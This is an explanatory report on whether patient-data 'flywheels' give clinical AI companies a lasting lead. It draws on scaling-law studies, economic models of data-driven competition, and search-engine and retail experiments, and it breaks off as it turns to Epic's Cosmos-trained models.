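# Data flywheels in clinical AI: does more patient data give a lasting lead?

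## How patient data could give a clinical AI company a lasting lead

Clinical AI is software that learns from past patients to help doctors and hospitals treat new ones. Many companies that make it hold large collections of patient records, images or test results, and they often say these collections protect them from competition. The idea is that hospitals generate data when they use the product, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more hospitals. This loop is usually called a data flywheel. If it works as described, a company that gathers data on many patients first will keep improving faster than companies that start later, and they will not catch up.

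### What the products do and what they learn from

The most visible clinical AI products read images and signals. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of authorised products, includes Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which flags suspected strokes on brain scans, and Hologic's Genius AI Detection, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Tempus ECG-Low EF looks for a weakly pumping heart in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. ArteraAI Prostate analyses slides of tumour tissue. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, none of which used generative AI.

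Much clinical software never appears on that list. Congress exempted some decision-support tools from FDA oversight if they meet certain conditions, such as letting the doctor review the basis of each recommendation (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Hospitals also run risk scores inside the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests, visits and notes. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals used such predictive AI in 2024, most often to estimate how inpatients would fare.

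Patient records are much easier to get than medical images and signals. More than 99% of US acute care hospitals outside the federal system had a certified EHR by 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC*. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2024), in *Health Data Platforms*, describe hospitals that scatter images and signals across several vendors' storage systems, pay high fees to retrieve each of their own images, and delete old files to save space. The two spent more than eight years on an algorithm that predicts which emergency patients have a blocked coronary artery. Only one of them could see the records, because only one was formally a hospital employee. The ECG traces were stored in PDF files, so the team had to write code to recover the numbers. They concede in a footnote that some of the delay was their own fault. Both hold large stakes in Dandelion Health, a company that prepares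 hospital data for AI developers, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but their account of the project is first-hand.

Two further kinds of data show whether a model was right. One is clinicians' corrections, such as a radiologist's edits to a draft report the software wrote. The other is patient outcomes, such as whether a later biopsy found cancer. A model can still learn what scans look like from millions of scans that have neither, but it can't learn from them which patients were ill.

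Hospitals are the first to hold nearly all of this data, and a few now supply it themselves. Mayo Clinic's *Rearchitecting Healthcare Data for More Cures* reports that the Mayo Clinic Platform covers 54 million de-identified patients (their data has no names or other identifying details) on four continents. Record vendors, laboratories and imaging companies hold copies where their contracts allow it.

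### The loop, link by link

The loop has five steps: use yields data, the company may keep the data, the data improves the model, buyers notice the improvement, and use increases.

HeartFlow, whose software calculates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan, is a working example of the early links. The US National Science Foundation helped fund the company, and according to NSF's *HeartFlow's AI-powered medical technology debuts on Nasdaq*, a cloud version launched in 2018 let HeartFlow use incoming data from clinicians for machine learning. Elsewhere, use yields little. The economist Andrei Hagiu, in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (2024), calls a loop naturally weak when use is hard to track, or reveals useful information very slowly or not at all. The heart attack project shows how that happens in a hospital. An invasive test settles whether an artery is blocked,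 but among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, doctors ordered a test for only 38.3%. The record didn't show whether the others had a blockage, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at the following 30 days, in which 15.6% of the untested patients at highest risk had a serious cardiac event. A product that learned only from the patients doctors chose to test could not identify the patients they missed.

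Whether the company may keep the patient data it receives depends on its contract with the hospital. *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate*, a guidance page from the US health department (HHS), sets out the rule that a contractor handling identifiable records for a hospital may de-identify them only if their agreement allows it. The contractor may then use the de-identified data for any purpose that other laws permit. A hospital that removes this permission from the contract still pays for the product but gives the company no data to keep.

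Makers of regulated products also need permission to turn data into a better model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that changes the device generally has to file again. Since 2022, US law has let makers avoid this by agreeing on future updates with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports a count by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. In the European Union, an update may trigger a new conformity assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* finds that the paperwork and cost often lead makers to sell a model that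 never changes.

These rules slow the loop but don't necessarily stop it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under a pre-agreed plan. The new version had to meet the same preset targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. A maker without such a plan can save up its data and file for a new version. It then updates its product only once per filing, much less often than the daily improvement that company brochures describe.

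Buyers notice a better model only if they measure it. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, Chang and colleagues found that 82% had checked the accuracy of at least some of their models, and 71% had checked all or most of them. But a hospital can check its own model without comparing it with a competitor's. A gradual loss of accuracy is harder to spot. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture such a decline because it is not a reportable event.

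Hospitals may also use a company's AI more for reasons unrelated to its quality. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 80% got at least some of it from the company that supplied their EHR. Among hospitals on the leading vendor's system, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals on all other systems. Better models, convenience, or large hospitals' tendency to adopt more technology in general could explain that gap, and the survey does not show which explanation is right.

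A failure at any step stops the loop. A hospital chain may send a vendor millions of scans, but if the contract forbids reuse, the vendor can't train its model on them. If the contract allows reuse but the vendor never files an update, doctors keep using the old model.

Even a complete loop may improve the product only for the customer who supplied the data. Hagiu distinguishes across-user learning, in which pooled data improves the product for every customer, from within-user learning, in which a customer's past use improves it only for that customer. Across-user learning produces a data network effect, where each hospital benefits from other hospitals' use of the product. Within-user learning makes it harder for a hospital to leave, but it doesn't help the company win new ones.

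### The argument over whether the lead lasts

Companies that hold patient data are confident that it gives them a lasting lead. Tempus, which sells cancer tests and data, calls its data collection "a proprietary advantage" in *Advancing the frontier of AI in healthcare*. *The Clinical Flywheel*, by Sivasailam, the founder of the Indian radiology company 5C Network, makes the fullest case. It claims a training set of more than three billion images and more than 10,000 corrections a day from over 400 radiologists. It argues that a newcomer would need the images, the corrections and the connected hospitals all at once, and that "small daily improvements accumulate into an insurmountable lead over time." However, it is a sales page that gives one accuracy figure and no measurements at two dates, so it offers no evidence that the model improved with use.

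The reasons underneath the salesmanship deserve more respect. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 turns up about ten times in a collection of a million patients and about a thousand times in a collection of 100 million, and ten cases are very few to learn from. Expert corrections cost specialists' hours, which a rival has to pay for again. Outcomes take time that money cannot shorten: a company that starts following patients today will know their five-year survival in five years. (It could buy old records from a hospital that kept them, which is why access to hospitals matters so much in this argument.)

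Hagiu and Wright, who have also modelled the contest formally, give the sceptics' reply in *Is knowledge power?*. Beyond a modest amount, more data often adds little value, so a rival needs only that amount to come close. Data also goes out of date, and rivals can find substitutes for it, copy the visible improvements or develop a better algorithm. Their example is speech recognition, where software such as Dragon once had to learn each user's voice. Researchers then used existing databases to train systems that needed little or no practice with a new speaker, and many companies could sell the result. Hagiu makes an exception for customer data that is truly unique and proprietary, which he says is rare.

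Medicine's counterpart to those speech systems is the foundation model, which a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The first stage, pretraining, often needs no diagnoses, since the model can learn by filling in hidden parts of a scan or a heartbeat recording. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to a particular task or hospital, usually with a much smaller set of labelled patient records. Some developers release open weights, meaning that anyone may download the model's parameters and run them under the attached licence. A newcomer that starts from open weights gets much of what the model learned from the pretraining data without holding that data. It still lacks the labelled patient records for fine-tuning, and possibly the rare cases.

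### How much improvement more data buys

Both sides agree that more data helps. They differ over how much, and a scaling law turns that into a number. It is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a model's error falls as data, model size or computing grows. Researchers first worked such laws out for language models, and *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) carries the approach over to patient records. For data alone the usual form is

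L(D) = E + B·D^(−β)

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, use this form to describe more than 120 ECG models that they trained on up to 2.3 million recordings. L is the loss on test patients, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth. D is the number of training samples. E is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because the signal does not contain the answer. B is a constant that sets the size of the error above the floor, and β, the scaling exponent, determines how fast that error shrinks as D grows.

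More data reduces only the part of the error above the floor, B·D^(−β). With k times the data, this reducible error is multiplied by k^(−β). Ten times the data therefore leaves 10^(−0.3), or 50%, of it if β = 0.3, and 79% if β = 0.1. To halve the reducible error, a company needs 2^(1/β) times the data, which for β = 0.1 is 2^10, or about 1,000 times. The table also includes the two exponents that Li and colleagues measured for models trained on labelled ECGs and tested on held-out patients from the same collection.

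| Exponent β | Reducible error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.129 (ECG, Transformer design) | 74% | about 215 times |
| 0.3 | 50% | about 10 times |
| 0.39 (ECG, ResNet design) | 41% | about 6 times |

The two ECG rows use the same recordings and the same six diagnoses, and differ only in network design. Starting from collections of equal size, one design needs a final collection about 36 times as large as the other's to halve its reducible error. The exponent therefore depends on what a company does with its data, not on the data itself, and a rival can use its own data better.

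The formula also gives the size of a leader's advantage. Suppose loss is a simple error rate and a leader makes 10 mistakes per 100 patients. More data could reduce only 2 of these, because the other 8 are the floor. A rival with a tenth of the data makes about 12 mistakes if β is 0.3, and about 10.5 if β is 0.1. A hospital would probably notice a gap of 2 mistakes per 100 patients, but it would need a large trial to detect a gap of 0.5.

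Sivasailam's comparison of the flywheel to compound interest is a poor fit, because interest grows with the sum already saved, whereas each further record brings less improvement than the one before. At a steady 10,000 corrections a day, a company that has collected for ten years would need another ninety to have ten times as many. Its daily intake would have to grow steeply every year for the improvement to keep pace.

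Other medical studies mostly show the same flattening. *Lingshu* (2025), on a model for medical images and text, reports that average accuracy rose from 52% with none of the developers' training data to 62% with all of it. The first quarter of the data brought the steepest gains, and the curve levelled off near the end, though accuracy on one set of harder questions was still improving. *Constructing Ophthalmic MLLM for Positioning-diagnosis Collaboration Through Clinical Cognitive Chain Reasoning* (2025) fits a power law to accuracy on eye images with an exponent of 0.068, so ten times the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.17. On one benchmark, a tenth of its carefully prepared data did about as well as all of a more ordinary set, which suggests that careful preparation can substitute for volume. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) warns that performance on actual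 tasks can level off or even get worse with scale. "More data" can also mean different things. *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026), on recordings from bedside monitors, measures hours of recording and number of labelled patients separately, and a company may have plenty of one but not the other.

The evidence so far concerns patients like those in the training data. Another hospital may have older patients, different scanners or different habits of ordering tests, differences known as distribution shift. External validation measures how much they reduce a model's performance by testing it on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Li and colleagues tested their ECG models on eleven outside datasets and found that improvements on data like the training data only partly carried over. For models trained on labelled ECGs,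 the average relationship implies that halving the reducible loss on such data would still leave about 91% of the reducible loss on outside data. Models that first learned from unlabelled signals did better, with 72% or 83% left depending on the design. A company whose data all comes from one kind of hospital may therefore have a lead at similar hospitals but very little lead elsewhere.

Medical studies usually report AUC rather than loss. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random one without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing models on the same patients, but it does not show how many false alarms a ward will get, which depends on where the hospital sets the threshold and how common the disease is.

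### Why a small fall in error can still matter

More data can still be valuable at a low exponent when mistakes injure people. If a model reads a million scans and gets 1% of them wrong, that is 10,000 wrong readings, and the 21% reduction that β = 0.1 allows (with no floor) prevents 2,100 of them. Hagiu and Wright argue that driver-assistance systems need moderate use to reach 90% accuracy and far more to reach 99.99%, but that most of the economic value may lie in that last stretch, because only then is the system safe enough to deploy widely. They call the infrequent scenarios that make the difference edge cases, and say these may be critical in fields such as rare diseases.

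The benefit can also be limited to a small group of patients, and an average score could easily hide it. In the heart attack project, among patients at the highest predicted risk, the death rate was 2.5 percentage points (32%) lower for those who arrived during shifts that tested more people. Across all patients, more testing had no detectable effect on health.

A larger collection of patient data can give a company a lead only if the extra data includes the dangerous cases, labelled with the correct answers. If safety is a threshold that a product either meets or doesn't, the leader has a large advantage while its product is the only one that meets it, and a smaller advantage once a second company's product does.

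### Telling a data advantage from other advantages

A lasting lead is an advantage in performance or sales that comes from exclusive data and persists after rivals have had years to respond. The hard part is showing that the exclusive data caused the advantage, because successful companies tend to have several advantages at once.

HeartFlow shows how hard it is to separate the effect of data from a company's other advantages. In its results statement for 2025, HeartFlow lists what it calls the world's largest coronary imaging dataset alongside adoption by more than 1,800 institutions, support in the cardiology societies' guidelines and more than 600 publications. Its newer algorithm for finding plaque in the arteries was 21% better than the first, by the company's own figure. AuntMinnie's *HeartFlow secures 510(k) for next-gen algorithm* reports that the algorithm needed a new FDA clearance,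 which the company announced alongside the insurer Cigna's decision to pay for the analysis. Medicare had also raised what it pays hospitals for the underlying heart scan from $175 to $357.13, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Heartflow, a leader in AI-powered imaging evaluations, files for IPO*. More scans mean more business for HeartFlow and for any other company that analyses them. The 21% improvement could itself come from more data, a better design or both.

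Each of the other advantages works without a flywheel. A trusted brand and published trials persuade doctors whether or not the model is still learning. Regulatory clearance keeps out companies that lack it, but most AI devices in the United States go through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Followers can therefore use the leader's cleared product as their comparator. Software that a hospital has already installed is cheap to extend and hard to replace, and a long sales contract holds a customer until it expires. One test is whether the leader would keep its customers if a rival received a full copy of its data. If it would, something other than the data is keeping them.

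Whether patient data has given a company a lasting lead depends on whether more data improved its product, whether rivals matched the product without that data, and how long any lead lasted. The best evidence on whether more data helped comes from training the same model on smaller and larger amounts of data and testing each version at outside hospitals. Comparing the product with its rivals requires testing them on the same patients. Showing that a lead lasted requires results over time, which a company that has only just pulled ahead does not yet have.

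## Economic models of competition between firms that learn from data

Whether a rival can catch up depends on how much each company still has to learn, and on how much money it will give up to win customers in the meantime. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modeled this mathematically. The version in the RAND Journal of Economics, Hagiu and Wright (2023), also covers privacy rules and takeovers aimed at acquiring data. Their model gives the exact condition under which a firm that starts with less data can win.

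### The model and its win condition

An incumbent (I) and an entrant (E) compete for the same customers in every period, such as a year. Each firm's product has a standalone value s, which is its value to a customer without any learning from data. For hospital software, s might reflect a good interface and reliable support. Learning adds value f(N), where N is the number of years in which the firm has already made sales. The learning function f rises with N until it reaches a ceiling, after which more data cannot improve the product. The firms may differ in s, f and N.

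The two firms compete on price. All customers agree on what each product is worth, so the firm that offers better value for money takes the whole market that year and alone gathers data from it. Everyone knows both firms' learning functions.

Suppose first that both firms have learned all they can. The same contest then repeats every year, and the entrant wins if

s_E + f_E ≥ s_I + f_I

with each f at its ceiling. The size of each firm's data collection no longer appears in the condition. If the entrant's software reaches the same ceiling with less data, the incumbent's extra years of records give it no advantage.

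Before the firms reach their ceilings, either may want to sell at a loss, because a sale this year brings data that raises later profits. The most a firm will give up is the difference between its discounted future profits if it wins this year and if it loses. Hagiu and Wright start from the final state, where the winner is known, and work backwards one step at a time, calculating these maximum discounts as they go. Their first proposition is that the entrant wins this year and every later year if

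s_E + A_E ≥ s_I + A_I

and that otherwise the incumbent always wins. Here A is the average value of a firm's learning over its whole future, assuming it wins every year from now on:

A = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ·f(N+1) + δ²·f(N+2) + …]

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar next year is worth today. Multiplying by 1 − δ makes the weights add up to one. In the paper, the condition is s_E − s_I ≥ Δ, where Δ = A_I − A_E is the incumbent's data advantage. The entrant's standalone product has to be better by at least this amount.

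The condition compares the firms' futures because a firm can pass expected later profits on to customers now through a lower price. Winning adds a year of data, which makes the next win easier, so the model contains a flywheel. But a firm that is behind may be the one to start it if that firm has a steeper learning curve or a higher ceiling. In this basic version, the firm that creates more total value always wins.

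### An incumbent hospital vendor against an entrant

Suppose an incumbent has sold diagnostic software to hospitals for ten years and an entrant has sold none. All values are invented and are in thousands of dollars per hospital per year, with δ = 0.9.

In one version of the market, the benefit of more data levels off early. One year of data adds 30 to the product's value, two years add a total of 40, and further data adds nothing. The incumbent has reached this ceiling, so A_I = 40. For the entrant, A_E = 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 30) + 0.81 × 40 = 35.1. The incumbent's product is better by 40 today, but Δ is only 4.9 because the entrant can catch up in two years.

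In the other version, which the model also allows, each year of data adds 4 and learning never stops. The incumbent's ten years of data are again worth 40 today, but the entrant always stays ten years behind. A_I is 76, A_E is 36, and Δ is the full 40.

Now give the entrant a better algorithm, which gets 25% more value from the same amount of data.

| Learning curve | Incumbent's lead from data today | Standalone advantage the entrant needs | The same, with a 25% better algorithm |
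|---|---|---|---|
| Flattens after two years | 40 | 4.9 | −3.9 |
| Rises by 4 a year without end | 40 | 40 | 31 |

The negative number means the entrant wins even if its standalone product is slightly worse. If learning flattens early, an algorithm about 14% better than the incumbent's is enough to overcome ten years of data. If learning continues at a steady rate, the entrant must learn about 2.1 times as fast.

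When the standalone products are equal, the incumbent cuts its price to cost, and the entrant has to sell at 40 below cost in the first year to win, because its software is weaker. It loses another 2.5 in the second year and earns 10 in every year after that. The plan has a present value of 38.75 per hospital, so a patient investor would fund it.

A hospital might still refuse the offer. The model measures all value in money, so a $40,000 discount fully makes up for missed diagnoses valued at $40,000. If a regulator or the hospital itself insists on a minimum accuracy, the entrant cannot sell its first version at any price and has to get its early data from somewhere other than sales. The model also assumes that the entrant can cover its losses, which a small company may struggle to do.

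Many learning curves are S-shaped. A product needs a minimum amount of data before it is useful, then improves quickly, then levels off. Hagiu and Wright show that on such curves, a technology that gives two competing firms the same head start can help either one. If neither firm has enough data to offer a useful product, the head start helps the firm closer to that minimum, usually the incumbent. If both products are already improving, the head start moves them closer to the point where they level off, which shortens the time in which the incumbent can profit from its lead. An open-weight foundation model could therefore protect an incumbent in a new area of medicine and weaken one in an established area.

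### Pooled learning and learning about one hospital

The numbers above assume across-user learning, which pools all hospitals' data. This only partly resembles an ordinary network effect. People join a telephone network to reach the other people on it, whereas a hospital cares how good its software is, not who else uses it. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, point out that a challenger can therefore make up for missing customers with purchased data or a better algorithm. They also note that a few large customers, such as big hospitals, can sometimes supply enough data. The firm also has to keep paying to collect, clean and process data, while the users of an ordinary network create much of its value themselves.

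With within-user learning, N is the number of times one particular hospital has bought the product. The vendor might, for instance, adjust its alerts to that hospital's patients and equipment. A hospital that leaves the vendor loses these adjustments, and the loss grows every year, so this kind of learning acts as a switching cost.

The condition for winning is the same for within-user and pooled learning, but the winner earns less from within-user learning because a hospital that expects to become dependent on a vendor will demand a better price before it signs. A hospital has no such reason to bargain under pooled learning, because its choice barely changes the total amount of data.

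A leading vendor has the most protection when its product both learns from all its customers' data and adjusts to each hospital over time. A hospital that switches to a new vendor alone loses the benefit of other hospitals' data. If it waits until the others have switched, it misses the adjustments the new vendor's product would have made for it in the meantime. Each hospital therefore wants to choose the vendor it expects the others to choose, and if they all expect that to be the incumbent, a better entrant can lose.

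Hagiu and Wright calculate how much better an entrant's product must be to overcome unfavorable customer expectations when both firms start with no data and give their products away. The entrant needs a standalone advantage equal to the discount factor, δ, times the value of pooled learning or of learning from a customer's own data, whichever is smaller. For example, if δ is 0.9, pooled learning is worth 20, and a hospital's own learning is worth 10 and complete after one year, the entrant must be better by 9. If either kind of learning is worth nothing, this hurdle disappears. Expectations can also matter under pooled learning alone if the product improves while customers are using it.

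### Seven limits, applied to clinical products

Hagiu and Wright list seven reasons why a lead in data may give little protection. One is that customers may not care much about what the data improves. People choose a television for its picture and care little about its programme recommendations. Likewise, a hospital buying a risk alert may care more about having it appear inside the record system than about a slight gain in accuracy.

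The benefit of more data may also level off early. Smart thermostats learn a household's preferences quickly, which helps explain why Nest, the first to make them, soon faced competition from ecobee and Honeywell. Software that measures one common feature on one kind of scan probably learns quickly too, while software that has to recognise hundreds of rare tumours probably keeps improving for longer as data accumulates.

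Old data can also lose its value. *Time and the Value of Data* argues that a limited amount of recent data can be better than unlimited older data, and that adding old data may even make a model less accurate. In medicine, a new cancer drug can make earlier survival figures a poor guide to how today's patients will do. Rare cases are an exception, and Hagiu and Wright name them as a common reason why data keeps its value. A twenty-year-old slide of a rare tumour still shows what the tumour looks like, even if the patient's treatment is obsolete. An archive may therefore remain useful for diagnosis long after it stops being useful for predicting treatment results.

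A firm's current stock of data is also only part of its position, because the win condition includes what each firm will learn later. Radsch (2026), on the opposite side of the policy debate, makes the related argument in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data is generated and who gets it. For a clinical AI company, contracts that let it keep future data may matter more than the data it already has.

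Rivals can copy an improvement more easily if they can see it. Suppose a company learns from its records that doctors should repeat a certain blood test after six hours. Once its software recommends this, any competitor can add the same rule without the records. Improvements to an image model are harder to copy because they are changes to millions of numbers that the company keeps secret.

Competitors may also be able to get substitute data. Hagiu and Wright describe VAAK, a Japanese start-up that trained software to spot shoplifters on 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage, which other start-ups could obtain fairly easily. A hospital that licenses its scans to one company can usually license them to another, unless it has agreed not to. A large collection may also lack the kind of data a product needs. The founder of x.ai, whose software arranged meetings by email, said that he needed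 examples of an automated agent negotiating with a person, and that Google's huge stores of email and calendars contained none. Billions of insurance claims are similarly little help in learning how radiologists correct a draft report.

The last limit is within-user learning on its own, which helps a vendor keep hospitals but not win new ones.

### When the leader must share its data

Hagiu and Wright find that forcing an incumbent to share its data with an entrant can hurt customers if the firms know in advance that sharing is coming. An entrant that expects to receive the data for free has less reason to sell below cost to get it. The incumbent then faces weaker competition and can charge more until the sharing takes place.

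The hospital example shows when this happens. The table uses the curve that flattens after two years, and assumes that both firms have the same algorithm and that a rule makes the incumbent hand over its data after one year. It shows the value each hospital receives after paying for the product, measured relative to what the incumbent's software would offer if it were sold at cost and had learned nothing from data.

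| Entrant's standalone advantage | Hospital's yearly benefit without the rule | With the rule, first year | With the rule, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 40 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

With an advantage of 2, the entrant is too weak to win without the sharing rule, although its discounts force the incumbent to lower its price a little. Under the rule those discounts stop, so hospitals lose 9 in the first year, but they gain 29 in every later year. With an advantage of 10, the entrant would have won anyway by selling below cost, so sharing brings hospitals no later gain, and they lose 30 in the first year. The rule switches from helping hospitals to harming them at an advantage of about 4.5. It raises the combined value to firms and hospitals at both 2 and 10, but at 10 the firms gain more than the total increase.

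The finding assumes that there are only two firms, that they have identical learning functions, that the incumbent has already reached the learning ceiling, and that shared data is as useful to the entrant as its own. The most important assumption is that, without sharing, the entrant would have competed by selling at a loss. If start-ups in a hospital market can't afford to do that, there is little early competition for a sharing rule to weaken. Hospitals also avoid the harm if firms don't expect the sharing, but a government can rely on surprise only once in an industry.

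Under within-user learning, data sharing harms customers in more cases, because firms would otherwise compete harder for each customer. Hagiu and Wright (2021) explain that privacy rules can also help the incumbent. A rule that slows the collection of new data delays the entrant but doesn't affect a firm that has already learned all it needs.

### Models in which one firm takes the whole market

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a much gloomier conclusion about competition. In their model, data makes it cheaper to improve a product. A firm that wants to raise its quality by x pays

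γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is its share of customers in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α how much data matters. If α is 0.4, the first small improvement costs a firm with 80% of customers 0.08 per unit of quality, and costs its rival with 20% four times as much, 0.32. The larger firm improves more, attracts more customers, and widens its cost advantage.

Given enough time, almost any initial difference in quality tips the market, leaving one firm with nearly all the customers. Both firms then have little reason to innovate, because the loser knows the leader could match any improvement at lower cost, and the leader knows the loser has given up. A new firm with better technology may never enter the market.

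The two models disagree partly because Prüfer and Schottmüller put no upper limit on quality. They acknowledge that with a limit, a smaller firm could catch up once the leader came close to it. They also hold prices fixed, as in a free search engine, so an entrant can't attract customers with a discount. For software that makes a single diagnosis, a limit on quality seems more realistic, given the error floor in scaling laws. A company that keeps adding diseases to its product has more room to improve, so Prüfer and Schottmüller's model may describe it better. Hospital software has a price, however, so an entrant could still compete by charging less.

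In their model, the leader in one market can also enter another and take it over if data from the first lowers the cost of improving a product in the second. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* predicts that companies with general-purpose AI will offer products in specialised sectors, including healthcare, partly to obtain the data.

The case for sharing is stronger here. When both firms can use all the data, the larger one no longer innovates more cheaply, which removes the force that tips the market. The net benefit to society is uncertain because two firms now pay for innovation instead of one, but in Prüfer and Schottmüller's simulations the gains outweigh the added cost when data matters a great deal. Graef and Prüfer (2021), in *Governance of Data Sharing*, call compulsory sharing urgent. Economists disagree on how the leader would respond. Prüfer and Schottmüller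 find that it would innovate no less than before. *Regulating Data on Digital Platforms* argues that it would innovate less, because rivals would get part of the benefit, but that the rivals would innovate more.

A third approach, a 2019 model by Farboodi and co-authors, assumes that data lets a firm choose better production techniques and so make higher-quality goods, according to Hagiu and Wright's summary. The model follows an industry of small firms that take prices as given, so it can trace how firms develop as they collect data. However, it has no entrant that deliberately undercuts a leader, which makes it less useful for studying competition between two hospital vendors.

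More recent work asks when better technology can stand in for data. Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, models a firm that predicts an outcome from one measurement. The firm learns from n people, and the measurement accounts for a share S of the variation in the outcome. Better technology raises S. While n is small, a higher S makes each additional person's data more valuable, so data and technology reinforce each other. Once n exceeds

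1 + (1/S)(2/S − 3)

a higher S makes additional data less valuable, and technology starts to replace it. If the measurement explains 1% of the variation, the switch comes at about 19,700 people. If it explains 10%, it comes at 171. Real clinical models use many measurements at once, so these numbers are no guide to how many patients a company needs. They do show that a weak signal keeps a large collection valuable for longer. Colla Rizzi concludes that compulsory sharing helps rivals most in young markets and does little in mature ones.

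The number of facts about each patient matters separately from the number of patients. Colla Rizzi cites a 2022 study by Carballa Smichowski and colleagues, who predicted outcomes from health data and found S-shaped returns to adding kinds of information. A company with complete records on fewer patients could therefore have an advantage over one with incomplete records on more patients.

The same disagreement has reached the debate over generative AI. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry (2026)*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that fears about control of data are overstated and that intervening early could harm innovation. Radsch replies, in effect, that regulators are wrong to focus on existing datasets and ignore the feedback loops that produce new ones.

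### Evidence from search engines and retail

Search engines are the best place to test these models, since every click gives feedback and Google gets far more clicks than anyone else. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) combines an experiment on 2,354 American computer users with internal records from Microsoft's Bing. It uses the records to estimate how results for new queries improve as more people search for the same thing. Each doubling of searches raised the share of users who clicked a result by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size took twice as much data as the last. Access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

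The experiment tested whether users would respond to better results. The researchers paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks and reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. That made the results noticeably worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points. In a simulation that combined the two parts, forcing Google to share its data left its market share unchanged at 88.9%.

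Habit and ignorance mattered more. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% picked Bing. Of those who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept using it afterwards. In the researchers' simulation, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%. Hagiu and Wright's model assumes that customers know how good each product is. That assumption fails for Google's users, and it fails in much the same way for hospitals that never test competing products on their own patients. An entrant could therefore match a leader's accuracy without winning its customers.

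Allcott and colleagues call their estimate from Bing's records more speculative than their experiment because it rests on strong assumptions and covers only new queries. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation. Earlier studies, as Allcott and colleagues describe them, found effects of similar size. He and colleagues (2017) found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click rate by about 2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 in the new estimate. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a gain of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th, compared with 6.1 in the new estimate.

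Chiou and Tucker found no loss of accuracy when search engines kept users' data for a shorter time. Prüfer and Schottmüller object that the change made individual users harder to identify but did not reduce the total volume of clicks, which is what matters in their theory. Similarly, a hospital company that removes names from its records may lose the ability to follow one patient over time but still learn from its patients as a group.

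Evidence from retail also points to diminishing returns. Colla Rizzi cites Bajari and colleagues' 2019 study of Amazon's sales forecasts among the work showing that each addition to a dataset improves prediction less than the one before.

*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in China with a technology company whose app suggests searches as people type. The app drew some of its suggestions from a larger firm's leading search engine. For 108 days the researchers cut off this supply for a random part of more than 2.3 million users, and clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6% on average.

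The loss was 8.1% to 9% in the first three weeks and 3.6% to 4.5% in the last three to four weeks. It was also smaller for queries on which the company had gathered more of its own data. Lei and colleagues conclude that relying on the leader's suggestions had slowed the company's data collection. This supports Hagiu and Wright's worry about free-riding, but the mechanism is different. Their entrant collects less data because it stops discounting, while this company collected less because users clicked on the leader's suggestions. A second experiment pointed to a compromise in which the company kept the leader's suggestions but ranked them lower.

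The Chinese company recovered about half its loss within 16 weeks because it learned from each click within seconds. A clinical company that learns from biopsies may wait weeks or months for each result, and one that predicts survival may wait years. An entrant in those fields could learn as much from each result as a search company does from each click and still need far longer to improve by the same amount, covering its losses in the meantime.

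## Epic's models trained on the records of more than 100 million patients

Epic Systems sells the electronic health record system that many of the largest US hospitals use. The records show what happened to patients over months and years, so Epic already has outcome data and does not have to wait for it. By August 2026, Epic had 43.7% of the market for record systems in acute-care hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

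Epic has used these records to train Comet, a foundation model since renamed Curiosity, which predicts what will happen to a patient next. When Epic published the first version in August 2025, no other model of this kind had been trained on as many medical events, so if a data flywheel works anywhere in clinical AI, it should work for Epic.

### Cosmos and its contributors-only rule

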